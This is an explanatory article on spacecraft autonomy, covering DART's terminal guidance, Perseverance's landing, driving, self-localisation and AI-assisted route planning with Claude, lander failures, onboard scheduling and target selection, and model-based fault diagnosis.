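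DART had a much smaller target, the asteroid Dimorphos, which is about 160 metres wide. The craft approached at 6.1 kilometres a second on 26 September 2022, and its own software steered for the last four hours. At first the camera could not separate Dimorphos from Didymos, the larger asteroid it orbits, so the software aimed at Didymos. About an hour before impact, the camera could distinguish Dimorphos and the software switched to it. The craft stopped manoeuvring about two and a half minutes before impact to keep its last pictures sharp, and struck about 25 metres from the centre of Dimorphos.

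DART's signal delay was only 38 seconds, so controllers could have steered for much of those four hours. The trouble is that late corrections are expensive. To move the impact point by a distance d with a time t left, a craft needs a sideways change in speed of:

Δv ≈ d / t

Moving the spacecraft's arrival point by one kilometre takes a velocity change of 0.28 metres a second with an hour left, but 6.7 metres a second with two and a half minutes left. Onboard software could correct the path using the newest picture, while controllers on Earth would have been working from an older one.

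### Matching the ground to a map

Earlier Mars landers used radar to measure their height and speed, but could not determine which part of the landing zone was below them. In 2021 Perseverance took pictures as it descended on its parachute, and its software matched landmarks in them to a stored map made from orbital images. The software then chose the safest spot within reach, using hazards that people had marked on the map before launch. *LunarLoc* (2025), a paper about locating rovers on the Moon, reports that the position fix was accurate to 10 metres. The target zone was more than six kilometres across, and NASA had earlier thought it too dangerous for a landing because it contained cliffs, dunes and boulder fields.

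OSIRIS-REx used a similar method to touch the asteroid Bennu in 2020, and came within about a metre of its target. If the software had predicted contact with a dangerous spot, it would have backed the craft away and the team could have tried again, which is not possible with a Mars lander. Companies now sell such systems too. Firefly's *Spacecraft Autonomy* advertises map matching and hazard avoidance, and cites the company's Blue Ghost Moon mission as proof that its vision systems work.

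### How Perseverance drives

Driving is less risky than landing because a rover can stop whenever its software finds no safe path. Perseverance's self-driving software, AutoNav, takes pairs of pictures with two cameras and uses the differences between them to calculate the distance to each point. It builds a height map of the ground ahead, rules out paths that are too steep or rocky, and drives a short way along the best one. It measures how far the rover has moved by tracking rocks and other features from one picture to the next, a method called visual odometry. Counting wheel turns is not enough because wheels slip on sand.

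The software descends from a system on the rovers Spirit and Opportunity. According to *Neural Radiance Maps for Extraterrestrial Navigation and Path Planning* (2026), all these versions plan only locally and don't use satellite maps to choose the wider route. People do this instead, sending the rover waypoints (fixed points along the route) and keep-out zones it must not enter.

*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues) reports that Perseverance had driven 42.3 kilometres by December 2025. It drove about 75 per cent of this in the mode where the software finds its own way around obstacles. NASA's usual figure of 90 per cent is higher because it counts all the distance that the software either drove or evaluated, as *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026) explains. The rover's longest drive in one day was 411.7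 metres, on 19 June 2025, all but about nine of them in the self-steering mode. The farthest it has driven without human review is 699.9 metres, over three Martian days.

People also decide how much risk the software may take. When Perseverance landed, its settings allowed slopes of up to 16 degrees. That was enough for nearly all driving on the crater floor, but for two months in 2024 the ground was too steep or too rocky to use AutoNav at all. Engineers later raised the limit after simulations showed that the rover could handle steeper slopes.

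A height map does not show whether the ground is firm. At a place the team named Midtoya, the wheels slipped by more than 94 per cent on slopes of about 20 degrees, so a metre of wheel rotation moved the rover less than six centimetres. The scientists gave up on the bedrock they had wanted to reach. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes a possible improvement. Its model is trained on pictures that Perseverance took before driving over a piece of ground, and learns to link the ground's appearance to how the wheels and suspension responded. The researchers tested it on a rover on Earth, mostly on flat ground with large rocks, and have not yet shown that it can recognise a slippery slope on Mars.

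### Finding its own place on the map

Small errors in visual odometry add up, and after a long drive the rover's estimate of its position can be wrong by as much as 35 metres. The software has to allow for this, so it may end a drive early because the rover might be near a hazard. If a rover 2.7 metres wide kept clear of every obstacle by the full uncertainty in its position, it would need a gap of 19.5 metres between obstacles when the uncertainty was 8.4 metres, and 5.7 metres when it was 1.5 metres.

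Until 2026 only people could correct the error. The rover sent a panorama to Earth, specialists matched it to orbital pictures, and the team sent back the position with the next instructions, which could take a day or more. Perseverance can now do this by itself, as JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) describes. (JPL is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the mission.)

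The rover first sights the Sun to correct its heading, so that the software only has to find the north-south and east-west errors in its position. It then takes five pairs of overlapping pictures covering the full circle around it. The software turns these into two overhead maps of the ground, one showing brightness in 25-centimetre squares and the other showing height in one-metre squares. It slides both across the stored orbital map, scores the match at each position, and uses the best match to correct the rover's position. An earlier proposal, *A GNC Architecture for Planetary Rovers with Autonomous Navigation Capabilities* (2019), compared slopes instead of heights, so that a constant height error in either map would not spoil the match.

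Nash and colleagues tested the method on panoramas from 264 earlier stops and measured its errors against positions that human specialists had worked out. Its accuracy was 0.36 metres overall, and 99 per cent of the results were within 0.93 metres. JPL's figure of 25 centimetres is the most common error, about one pixel of the orbital map.

The first fix in regular operations came on 2 February 2026, after the rover had driven 159 metres by itself. The calculation takes about two minutes on a fast processor originally used for the Ingenuity helicopter, but sending it the images takes another half hour. The main computer accepts a position only if two runs agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. On 2 February the first run failed, but the next two gave identical answers. The fix moved the rover's estimated position by 1.27 metres and cut the uncertainty from 8.4 metres to 1.5. A second fix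 on 16 February moved the estimate by 35 centimetres.

JPL expects this to allow drives of "potentially unlimited distances" without contact. But the method works only in daylight and within the rover's stored map, which covered roughly one square kilometre in February. *ShadowNav* (2024) proposes an alternative for dark parts of the Moon, in which a rover lights nearby crater rims with its own lamp and matches them to craters on an orbital map.

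### The drives that Claude planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed waypoints chosen by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Engineers at JPL used it as a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, to do a job that human planners had done for 28 years.

JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Claude used pictures from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars, and slope data calculated from elevation maps. Claude identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous route with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers also supplied data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its draft.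 It also wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL had created for Spirit and Opportunity.

The engineers ran these commands through a simulated copy of the rover that they use every day. It modelled more than 500,000 variables to predict the rover's positions and any hazards along the way. They then reviewed the route and made minor changes. For example, they divided the route more finely in one narrow corridor because pictures from the rover's cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images did.

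The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Claude did all its planning on Earth, and the rover's own software did the driving. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the paths the software compared from moment to moment during the second drive. That drive took two and a half hours, at an average of about 98 metres an hour, which is close to the rover's usual speed when it steers itself.

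The drivers changed the draft route before they sent it, so JPL's description of the route as made "without the input of human route planners" is true only of the draft. According to Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result, the engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve their planning time. The drives show that a general-purpose model can write a usable plan from orbital data. But there were only two, and people checked and corrected the plans, so they are little evidence of how often an unchecked plan would fail. That failure rate would matter on a craft that had to plan for itself.

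### Where the loop breaks

Schiaparelli, a European test lander, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 because of a bad estimate of its orientation. When its parachute opened, the craft swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure, and the sensor stayed at its maximum reading for about a second. The software kept adding up that reading until its estimate of the craft's orientation was about 165 degrees out, which is nearly upside down. The radar was working, but the software used the orientation to turn the radar's distance into a height:

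height = distance × cos(angle from vertical)

The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 kilometres became a height of −3.6 kilometres. The software did not check whether a height below ground was plausible. It released the parachute, fired the engines for three seconds instead of about 30, and started the post-landing routine. Schiaparelli fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 540 kilometres an hour.

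The Japanese company ispace lost its first Hakuto-R Moon lander in April 2023, even though the lander's software checked whether sensor readings were plausible. As the lander crossed a crater rim, the ground below it dropped by about three kilometres, and the radar reading jumped. The software rejected the jump as too large to be real and relied on its own estimate of the lander's height instead. That estimate reached zero when the lander was still about five kilometres up. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell. The company had changed the landing site late in the design, and its simulations had not properly covered the ground on the way to the new one. A rule based on how long the radar and the estimate had disagreed might have saved the lander, because a steady disagreement can mean that the estimate is wrong.

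Ingenuity, the small helicopter that Perseverance carried to Mars, flew for the last time on 18 January 2024. It measured its motion by tracking features on the ground with a downward-looking camera, but on this flight it was over smooth sand ripples that had very few features to track. Engineers think poor speed estimates made it land while still moving sideways. The hard touchdown tipped it over quickly enough to snap its rotor blades.

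Perseverance had the same problem later that year. Maimone and colleagues describe a 75-metre stretch of ground so bland that it caused 34 failures of visual odometry, 42 per cent of the mission's total up to December 2025. Two drives ended early, but the rover was unharmed and could wait for people to change its rules, which a helicopter in flight or a lander during descent can't do. The new rules required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres, since the ground was firm and the rover could still free itself if its wheels spun for that whole distance.

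### Arriving at another star

An interstellar probe would have much poorer maps. Astronomers found Proxima b, a planet of the nearest star to the Sun, from the star's wobble, which does not by itself reveal the tilt of the planet's orbit. The planet orbits about seven million kilometres from its star, so an unknown tilt leaves its position uncertain by millions of kilometres. Better telescopes may reduce this uncertainty before launch, but the probe would still have to find the planet and work out its orbit itself.

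Speed makes this harder. With a time t left, a probe at speed v is a distance vt from its target. A camera with an angular error θ can't reliably detect a miss smaller than θvt, and correcting that miss takes a sideways change in speed of:

Δv ≈ θvt / t = θv

The time cancels out, so waiting for a closer look does not make the correction any smaller. With the camera from the earlier example, the correction is three centimetres a second for DART. For a probe at a fifth of the speed of light it is 300 metres a second, about as much as New Horizons could manage with all its fuel. A lightweight probe may therefore have to stay on the course its launch gave it and turn its camera towards the planet. An Earth-sized planet would be ten pixels wide in that camera's images about 70 minutes before closest approach.

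At a fifth of the speed of light, stars would appear shifted from their positions in an ordinary catalogue. A star directly to one side would appear 11.5 degrees closer to the direction of travel. The software can calculate this shift exactly, and could also use it to measure the probe's speed.

A flyby probe could not turn round for a second pass. DART also had only one chance, but NASA could have built another craft within a few years. A probe that slowed down and went into orbit would have more time, but it would have to make a map before it could land by matching pictures to it. Other spacecraft had already made the map that Perseverance used.

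### A mission without commands

AstroForge, a Californian company that hopes to mine asteroids, plans to fly a spacecraft called Autonomy-1 in 2027 that would orbit the Earth and send back data without receiving any commands. *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026) quotes the company's claim that this will be the first mission to run "without a single command from the ground" after it separates from its rocket. According to Футуро, a Ukrainian site that translated Wall's article, a decision-making system called Solo would sit on top of the company's conventional flight software and also operate a NASA-built light sensor.

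AstroForge intends to test Solo first on DeepSpace-2, a mission to a near-Earth asteroid scheduled for late 2026. Solo would make decisions from real data on that mission, but the craft would not carry them out. Autonomy-1 also depends on Stoke Space's Nova, a rocket that has never flown. *Stoke Space raises $1 billion for fully reusable rockets* (Dinner, 2026) gives early 2027 as the target for Nova's first launch.

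The company's record is a reason for caution. Its first satellite failed to demonstrate ore processing in 2023, and it lost contact with its second craft, Odin, soon after launch in 2025. AstroForge's *Odin't* describes how the company's ground stations had trouble and how an amateur radio operator in Germany picked up the first signal. If Solo works, it could help a craft survive a similar loss of contact.

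If Autonomy-1 succeeded, it would show that a spacecraft can start itself up, manage its power, point its instrument and send home data without an operator. Pioneer 4 also flew without commands in 1959, but it made no real choices. Autonomy-1 would provide little evidence about navigation in deep space, because it would not have to find an asteroid or land on anything. A craft in Earth orbit has already completed an autonomous rendezvous using a single camera, according to *Starfish Space announce Autonomous Rendezvous and Proximity mission success with Impulse Space* (Bergin, 2025). If nothing unexpected happened during Autonomy-1's flight, a fixed sequence might have worked just as well. The most useful result would be a record of the choices Solo made when something went wrong.

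## Planning the work and choosing what to study

Once a spacecraft reaches its destination, people or software must decide what it does each day. The easiest part is scheduling tasks that people have already chosen. Picking out targets that match criteria people have set is harder, and noticing something nobody expected and working out what question it raises is much harder. Spacecraft already do the first two, but none has yet come up with a scientific question of its own.

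### Remote Agent

In May 1999, NASA gave a program called Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1 for parts of several days. Engineers sent it goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation, and the program worked out the steps. It had three main parts:

- The planner turned goals into a timetable. It gave the camera, the engine and other equipment a timeline each, then searched for an arrangement of activities that broke no rule. When it reached a dead end, it went back and tried a different choice.
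- The executive carried out the timetable. It broke each activity into commands and could wait for a condition, such as the camera being ready, instead of a set time.
- Livingstone, the fault-finding part, compared sensor readings with a model of how each component should behave. When they disagreed, it looked for the likeliest explanation and suggested a way to recover.

The engineers simulated several faults. In one, the camera appeared to be stuck on, so the existing plan no longer worked and the planner produced a new one. A real software fault interrupted the experiment, but Remote Agent still met the experiment's goals. Deep Space 1 then returned to following commands from Earth, but a later planner called CASPER ran for more than a decade on Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite.

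### Why fixed timetables waste time

Mars rovers worked to fixed timetables until October 2023. A master sequence woke the rover and started each activity at set times, then put the rover back to sleep. People on Earth had to write this sequence before they knew how long a drive would take or how cold the motors would be. They guessed high because a low guess could drain the battery.

*In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, cites a study of the Curiosity rover which found that activities took, on average, 28 per cent less time than was set aside for them. The rover could not use the leftover time, because the next activity still waited for its scheduled start. Waiting also wasted energy, since a rover that is awake uses more power than its generator supplies.

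High estimates could also mean dropping work from the plan. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) gives an example from 2015, when Curiosity's team dropped one task and cut back weather measurements because the predicted battery charge was too low.

### How Perseverance makes its own timetable

Perseverance switched to software called On Board Planner on 5 October 2023. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes how the software adjusts the rover's timetable to conditions on Mars and to how long activities actually take. The planner is AI in the older sense of a program that searches for a solution using explicit rules, and it does not learn from data.

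People still choose the activities. For each one, the plan they send to the rover specifies:

- when it may start and how long it should take
- its priority, and whether it is mandatory or optional
- which other activities must finish first
- how much power, energy and data storage it needs
- which motors or instruments have to be warm.

The plan also has overall limits, such as the lowest charge the battery may reach and the charge that must remain when the next plan takes over. The software then builds a timetable:

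1. Take the highest-priority activity that has no place yet.
2. List the times at which it may start.
3. Remove times that clash with other activities or come before something it depends on.
4. Remove times that would break a limit on power, energy or data.
5. Put the activity at a suitable remaining time, along with any heating it needs. If no time remains, leave it out.
6. Move on to the next activity without revisiting earlier choices.

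To check the battery, the software predicts its charge at each time t:

charge(t) = charge now + energy generated by t − energy used by t

The charge has to stay above the minimum until the end of the plan. The software also schedules naps to help with this.

Because the planner never revisits a choice, it can miss a better timetable. For example, it might schedule a panorama for 1 pm that could run at any time until 3 pm. It would then leave out a lower-priority activity that can run only at 1 pm, even though moving the panorama would make room for both. Remote Agent's planner could go back and fix this kind of mistake, but doing so takes computing time. Perseverance's main processor runs at 133 megahertz, slower than a home computer of the late 1990s, and the planner shares it with about 90 other software tasks. Building a timetable took six seconds on average in the first year. People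 on Earth know the order in which the planner will place activities, so they can often spot such a clash beforehand.

Gaines calls heating by far the most complicated part. A motor has to be warm before it moves, and warming it takes longer in the morning cold, so the energy an activity needs depends on when it starts. Two activities that use the same motor can share the heating if they run close together. The planner treats the temperature as constant within blocks of about 10 minutes to keep the search short.

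A separate program, the plan controller, checks the timetable about once a second. If the rover is idle and a later activity is ready, the controller starts it early. If an activity isn't ready at its start time, perhaps because a motor is still cold, the controller delays it. It cancels the activity if the delay gets too long, and the planner then tries to reschedule it.

The controller can make these small changes without a new timetable. The planner builds a new one when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected, when the rover wakes up, and about once an hour while the rover is awake. Building a timetable takes several seconds, so the planner leaves a short gap before any newly scheduled activity can start.

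The planner cannot move the periods set aside for communication with Earth. It operates the instruments indirectly, by starting the same kind of command sequences that people used before. The software that protects the rover from human mistakes also protects it from mistakes by the planner.

### An example with three activities

Suppose the battery holds 900 watt-hours (Wh) at noon and people have set a minimum of 500 Wh, which leaves 400 Wh to use. The energy figures below include heating and time awake, minus what the generator supplies.

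| Activity, in order of priority | When it may start | Predicted time | Predicted energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | From noon | 90 minutes | 240 Wh |
| Photographs of the new site | After the drive | 30 minutes | 60 Wh |
| Film of dust devils (optional) | After the photographs | 40 minutes | 120 Wh |

The drive, the photographs, and the film would together take 420 Wh, which is 20 Wh over the limit. The planner schedules the drive for noon, the photographs for 1:30 pm, and a sleep period for 2 pm, and leaves out the film.

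The ground turns out to be easy, and the drive ends at 1:10 pm after using only 190 Wh. The controller starts the photographs at once, and the planner builds a new timetable because the drive finished early. The battery is at 710 Wh. The photographs will bring it down to 650 Wh and the film to 530 Wh, which is above the minimum, so the planner adds the film at 1:40 pm.

If the drive had instead taken two hours and used 310 Wh, the controller would have delayed the photographs until 2 pm. Taking them would have left the battery at 530 Wh, with too little spare energy for the film.

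A fixed timetable would have had to allow for the slow drive, so on the easy ground the rover would have sat awake for 50 minutes before taking its photographs, and it would not have made the film.

### What the planner has achieved

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that On Board Planner had run more than 400 plans over more than 700 Martian days by December 2025. It had carried out over 12,000 activities that scientists and engineers requested, and had revised its timetable an average of 16 times a day.

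Gaines reports that the planner added nearly 800 metres of driving in its first year, including 75 metres on a single drive. Some measurements also improved. SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the rover's arm, works best within a certain temperature range. Under the fixed timetables it often got too warm, because people had scheduled enough heating time for a colder day. The planner can start heating later if the day is warm.

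An earlier talk by Chien (2025), also called *Trusted AI on Mars*, includes an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days. The rover completed 96 per cent of the optional activities in that period, which added about 7.7 per cent to the work it would otherwise have done. Chien thinks the planner helps more by saving energy. The rover needs fewer days spent mostly recharging, so the main investigations move faster.

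Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) puts the overall gain in science productivity at more than 10 per cent. A rover that could reuse all the time saved by the 28 per cent under-run would do about 39 per cent more (1 / 0.72 ≈ 1.39), but much of that time is hard to use. The battery may be low, the Sun may have set, or the rover may have finished everything on its list and have to wait for people to look at its latest pictures and choose what comes next.

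In the planner's first year, the team traced five problems to flaws in the software. Two of them made the rover miss some activities, once because the planner failed to schedule an activity and once because the software rejected a whole plan. The team did not go back to fixed timetables after either problem.

The planner was managing Perseverance's timetable in July 2024 when the rover drilled into Cheyava Falls, a rock that may preserve signs of ancient life, but people had chosen the rock. Letting software make more of these choices might save much more time than better timetables do. Stahl describes a test at a Mars-like site on Earth in which a rover whose software planned from broad goals finished a science campaign 80 per cent faster than a rover using traditional methods.

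### Choosing rocks for a laser

Curiosity can measure what a rock is made of from up to seven metres away. Its ChemCam instrument uses a laser to vaporise a spot less than a millimetre wide, and the colours of light from the hot vapour show which chemical elements the rock contains. When the rover has just driven to a new place, nobody on Earth has seen the rocks around it. Sending pictures home and waiting for a target often takes until the next day.

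Since 2016, Curiosity has been able to choose targets itself, using software called AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science):

1. Photograph the ground with a navigation camera.
2. Look for edges where the brightness changes sharply, and treat each closed outline as a possible rock.
3. Measure the size, shape, brightness and distance of each one.
4. Discard those that are too small or too far away.
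5. Score the rest against a profile that scientists have chosen, such as large, pale rocks.
6. Aim ChemCam at the highest scorer and fire.

AEGIS can also correct the aim when people have picked the target. At five metres, a pointing error of three thousandths of a radian moves the laser spot by 1.5 centimetres, enough to miss a thin vein of mineral.

*AI actually flying on spacecraft today is a narrow fix* (Brown, 2026) gives the accuracy of the rover's targeting system, AEGIS, as 93 per cent. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often a blind shot would succeed. If nine-tenths of the ground were bedrock, a laser pointed anywhere would hit bedrock about 90 per cent of the time. Over the 2.5 kilometres of new ground where researchers measured AEGIS, they expected aiming without it to hit the material they most wanted about 24 per cent of the time, so AEGIS was nearly four times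 as good as chance.

The 93 per cent figure measures how well AEGIS's choices matched the scientists' request. If they ask for pale rocks and a major discovery is in a dark one, AEGIS can score perfectly and still miss it. Brown argues that AI on spacecraft today is a set of narrow fixes for limited communication and has little to do with machine judgement. That description fits AEGIS, although AEGIS mainly saves time, while software that selects data saves bandwidth.

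### Choosing which data to send home

A lander on Jupiter's moon Europa could collect far more data than it could transmit. Stahl says a single instrument might gather 40 times as much in one minute as the lander could send in its whole lifetime. If the instrument ran for an hour, the lander could send at most 1/2,400 of its data. Ordinary compression would not shrink the data enough, so software on the lander would have to summarise the measurements and choose which ones to send.

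Mars rovers have already used simple versions of this. Software on Spirit and Opportunity could search a series of pictures for dust devils or clouds and send back only the ones that showed them. Perseverance's PIXL instrument scans a rock with X-rays point by point, and its software can make it spend longer on points with promising chemistry during the scan.

More ambitious systems are in development. Stahl reports that Europe's Rosalind Franklin rover will use AI in its search for organic compounds on Mars, and that NASA's Dragonfly will use similar technology on Titan. Both are due to launch in 2028. JPL has also built the Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor, an experimental set of instruments that uses machine learning to select the data most worth sending. Ono and colleagues expect later missions to need this selection even more, because they might carry a device that reads long molecules such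 as DNA, which would produce data far faster than a distant craft could transmit.

The software may throw away the most important result. A program trained to recognise cells found on Earth might give a low rank to life that looks different. Engineers can reduce this risk by reserving part of the transmission for data that fit no known category, and another part for a random sample. The craft can also store the raw measurements until people have read its summary, but only if it has enough memory and lasts long enough.

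Ono and colleagues want onboard AI to provide verifiable proof of the information it sends. This is possible for some claims, such as the position of a peak in a spectrum, but much harder for the claim that the other 2,399 parts contain nothing interesting.

### Responding to a plume on Triton

A probe would need all these skills together to study a plume on Neptune's moon Triton. As the first section showed, a probe flying past may have to respond before controllers on Earth can. Ono and colleagues describe what its software would do.

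The spacecraft would first check that the plume was real, because a speck caused by radiation or a bright ridge can look like one. Suppose the detector gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of pictures. If the spacecraft took a second picture after each alarm, and the errors were independent, only about one false alarm in a hundred would recur. But errors are not always independent. A bright ridge would appear in both pictures, so the software also has to compare the suspected plume's colours, chemistry and brightness with what scientists expect of a plume.

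Changing course towards the plume would alter the time and angle of every observation, so the craft would also have to rebuild its timetable and adjust its instruments. Afterwards it would label the data and save them to help plan the next flyby.

Spacecraft near Earth have done simpler things of this kind. In 2004 Earth Observing-1 detected heat from the Antarctic volcano Erebus and arranged to photograph the volcano again. In 2025 JPL tested software that let a small satellite look at the ground ahead, check it for clouds and decide within about 90 seconds where to point the camera. People had specified what both systems should look for. The systems also had pictures of the Earth to learn from, whereas the only close pictures of Triton are Voyager 2's.

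People could write some of the science plan for Triton in advance, as a list of measurements for the craft to choose from. For example, if it detects complex hydrocarbons on one flyby, it could tune its instruments on the next to look for amino acids or fatty acids, which might be signs of life.

Software can also weigh competing explanations. Sunlight might drive Triton's plumes by warming nitrogen ice, or the heat might come from inside the moon. Suppose that scientists give internal heat a probability of 30 per cent. They think a look at the night side would reveal a plume half the time if that explanation is right, but only a tenth of the time if sunlight is responsible. The probability of internal heat after seeing a plume there comes from Bayes' rule:

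(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.68

If the craft sees no plume, the probability falls to about 0.19. The observation is worthwhile because either result would change the estimate substantially. The software could make the same calculation for every observation it has time for and choose the one likely to provide the most information. Ono and colleagues note that researchers have tested planning methods based on expected information.

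The calculation works only if the right explanation is on the list. If a recent impact caused the plume, the software would still divide the probability between sunlight and internal heat. To form a new question, it would have to detect that neither explanation fits well and generate a third.

Machines have done this in narrow settings on Earth. According to a 2009 paper, a laboratory robot called Adam proposed which genes in yeast make certain enzymes, then ran experiments to test its proposals. But its builders had given it a detailed model of how yeast works. A probe at Triton would have no comparable model of what lies under the ice.

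### Why success on known worlds may not carry over

The formula that Hein and Baxter borrow from Goertzel helps explain what could go wrong. Leaving goals aside, it adds up a machine's expected success in each environment, weighted by how likely that environment is. Suppose there are two environments, one like the worlds that spacecraft have already explored and one unlike them. A specialist succeeds 90 per cent of the time in the familiar environment and 5 per cent in the unfamiliar one, while a generalist succeeds 60 per cent of the time in both.

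| Mission | Chance of a familiar environment | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Mars rover | 90 per cent | 0.815 | 0.6 |
| A probe to another star | 10 per cent | 0.135 | 0.6 |

The specialist is the better choice for Mars but a very poor one for the star, even though its software is the same. Good results in the solar system are therefore weak evidence of how a machine will do elsewhere. Engineers can't calculate the scores for a real interstellar mission because nobody knows how likely each environment is or how often the machine would succeed in it.

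Hein and Baxter's assumption that an Explorer would score almost nothing in an unfamiliar environment is probably too pessimistic. Gravity, light and chemistry work the same way around other stars, so a program that finds the edges of rocks on Mars might well find them on Proxima b. It would be more likely to fail at interpreting the rocks.

They also consider giving the probe a workshop so that it could build a bigger telescope, for example. This would let the craft do more but would not help the software recognise a situation that its training never covered. The workshop could even make things worse, because a new telescope might shift the craft's centre of mass, so that it used more fuel to point itself and ran out sooner.

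One proposal for the Philosopher, the type of probe that writes its own science plan, is a Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself. It makes a change only after proving that the change will improve its expected results, so in principle it never does worse than the program it started with. But a proof about an unknown world has to start from assumptions about that world. If those assumptions are wrong, the program can make a change it has proved will help and end up doing worse.

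They also make a more practical suggestion, that people could send a probe a newer AI by radio or laser during its flight to another star. A program of 10 gigabytes would take about two and a half years to send at 1,000 bits a second, which is short compared with a flight of several decades. The new program would still have to run on a computer built before launch.

### Learning from a few examples

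Ellery's objection that neural networks cannot learn from single examples applies to how engineers train them. Training makes small changes to millions or billions of a network's internal numbers, and the network usually needs many examples to learn a new category well. A probe that had observed one strange plume could not train a new plume detector from it.

Large language models can apply the pattern in an example to a new case without further training, if a person puts both in the model's input. A scientist could show a vision-language model two labelled pictures of an odd deposit and ask it to find more. Engineers did something similar when they gave Claude data from years of driving Perseverance before it planned two of the rover's drives.

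This answers Ellery's objection only in part. A model can learn from two examples because it has already trained on an enormous number of others, and it does best when the new thing combines familiar features. It still needs a large training set, but that data no longer has to come from the planet the probe will visit. The model also retains what it learns this way only while the example stays in its input, so a probe on a long mission would need to keep good records or retrain the model.

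AI systems also did much more of their own research in 2026, proving famous mathematical conjectures and choosing experiments to improve other AI models. This makes it much harder to argue that software cannot form and test ideas. But that work is easier to check or repeat than a probe's observations. A computer can check a proof line by line, and a researcher can repeat a failed machine-learning experiment the same afternoon. A probe passing Triton might get one look at a plume, with ageing instruments and no independent way to check its conclusion.

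Tremper (2026) writes in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space* that AI is not yet intelligent enough to handle the unknowns of space travel and keep a crew safe. The standard can be lower for science without a crew, since a bad hypothesis may waste only some observing time. Even so, no deep space mission is known to have used a language model to choose its observations, or to have tested a hypothesis that its own software formed.

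Researchers will also find it hard to test this ability on Earth. They can't learn much by giving a current model Cassini's early pictures of Enceladus to see whether it discovers the plume, because its training data almost certainly included articles about the plume. A fair test would need data that nobody has described yet, or a simulated world whose geology and chemistry the researchers invented and kept secret.

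## Detecting faults and recovering from them

Software diagnosing a spacecraft's faults has to find the cause that best fits the readings, much as it would when explaining a plume on Triton. Faults are easier to explain in one respect, because engineers built the craft and know how each part should behave. But the broken part may be the sensor, radio or computer that the diagnosis depends on.

### Limits, rules and spare units

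Most spacecraft protect themselves without working out exactly what has gone wrong. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) describes the usual approach as a mixture of preset thresholds, confirmation times and human supervision. For a gyroscope, the rules might be:

1. Read the gyroscope once a second.
2. If the reading is over the limit three times in a row, declare a fault.
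3. Restart the gyroscope.
4. If the fault returns, switch to the spare.
5. If the spare gives the same reading, assume the craft really is spinning and enter safe mode.

The confirmation time in step 2 prevents false alarms. If noise pushes one reading in a thousand over the limit, a rule that acted on single readings would raise about 86 false alarms a day. Three such readings in a row would occur by chance about once in 32 years, provided the errors are independent. Waiting for confirmation also slows the response to real faults.

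A limit can also be too tight. In December 1998, NASA's NEAR probe shut down its engine at the start of an important burn because the jolt of ignition exceeded a limit that engineers had set too low. It went into orbit around the asteroid Eros more than a year late.

A spare part helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the part it backs up. *Perseverance Rover and Mars Odyssey Glitch Out at the Same Time* (Rabie, 2026) reports that the Perseverance rover went into safe mode in November 2026 after a malfunction in both of the radios it uses to send large amounts of data to orbiters. Engineers on Earth had to look for the cause.

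Mission planners can also leave a margin for faults. On 21 November 2026, a software fault cut short a 37-minute burn meant to bring BepiColombo, a European and Japanese craft, into orbit around Mercury. *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the burn achieved only about 77 per cent of the planned change in speed. When contact resumed, controllers found the craft in safe mode, but Mercury had captured it anyway. The European Space Agency had planned several burns and, according to its *Latest updates*, had designed the sequence to cope with unexpected events. The craft did not need to diagnose the fault, which people could trace afterwards.

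### Diagnosis from a model

A rule links a symptom to a response, so engineers have to foresee the symptom. Model-based diagnosis starts instead from a description of how the healthy spacecraft works. Livingstone, the fault-finding part of Remote Agent, did this on Deep Space 1 in 1999. The general method is:

1. Predict what each sensor should read, given the commands and the way healthy parts behave.
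2. Compare the predictions with the readings.
3. If they disagree, find the smallest sets of failures that would explain all the readings.
4. Rank these explanations by likelihood.
5. Choose an action that restores what the craft needs, then check the readings again.

A set of failures is "smallest" in this sense if removing any one of them leaves a set that no longer explains the readings. Programs usually try single failures before combinations, because single failures tend to be more likely and there are fewer of them. A craft with 100 parts has 100 possible single failures, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three.

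Suppose a tank feeds gas through a valve to a small thruster. The software has told the valve to close and the valve's position sensor reads closed, but the pressure in the tank is falling. With some invented failure rates, the explanations are:

| Explanation | Chance beforehand | Share after the pressure falls |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure sensor is drifting | 1 in 500 | 64.5 per cent |
| The valve is shut but leaks | 1 in 1,000 | 32.2 per cent |
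| The tank leaks | 1 in 10,000 | 3.2 per cent |
| The valve is stuck open and its position sensor is wrong | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 per cent |

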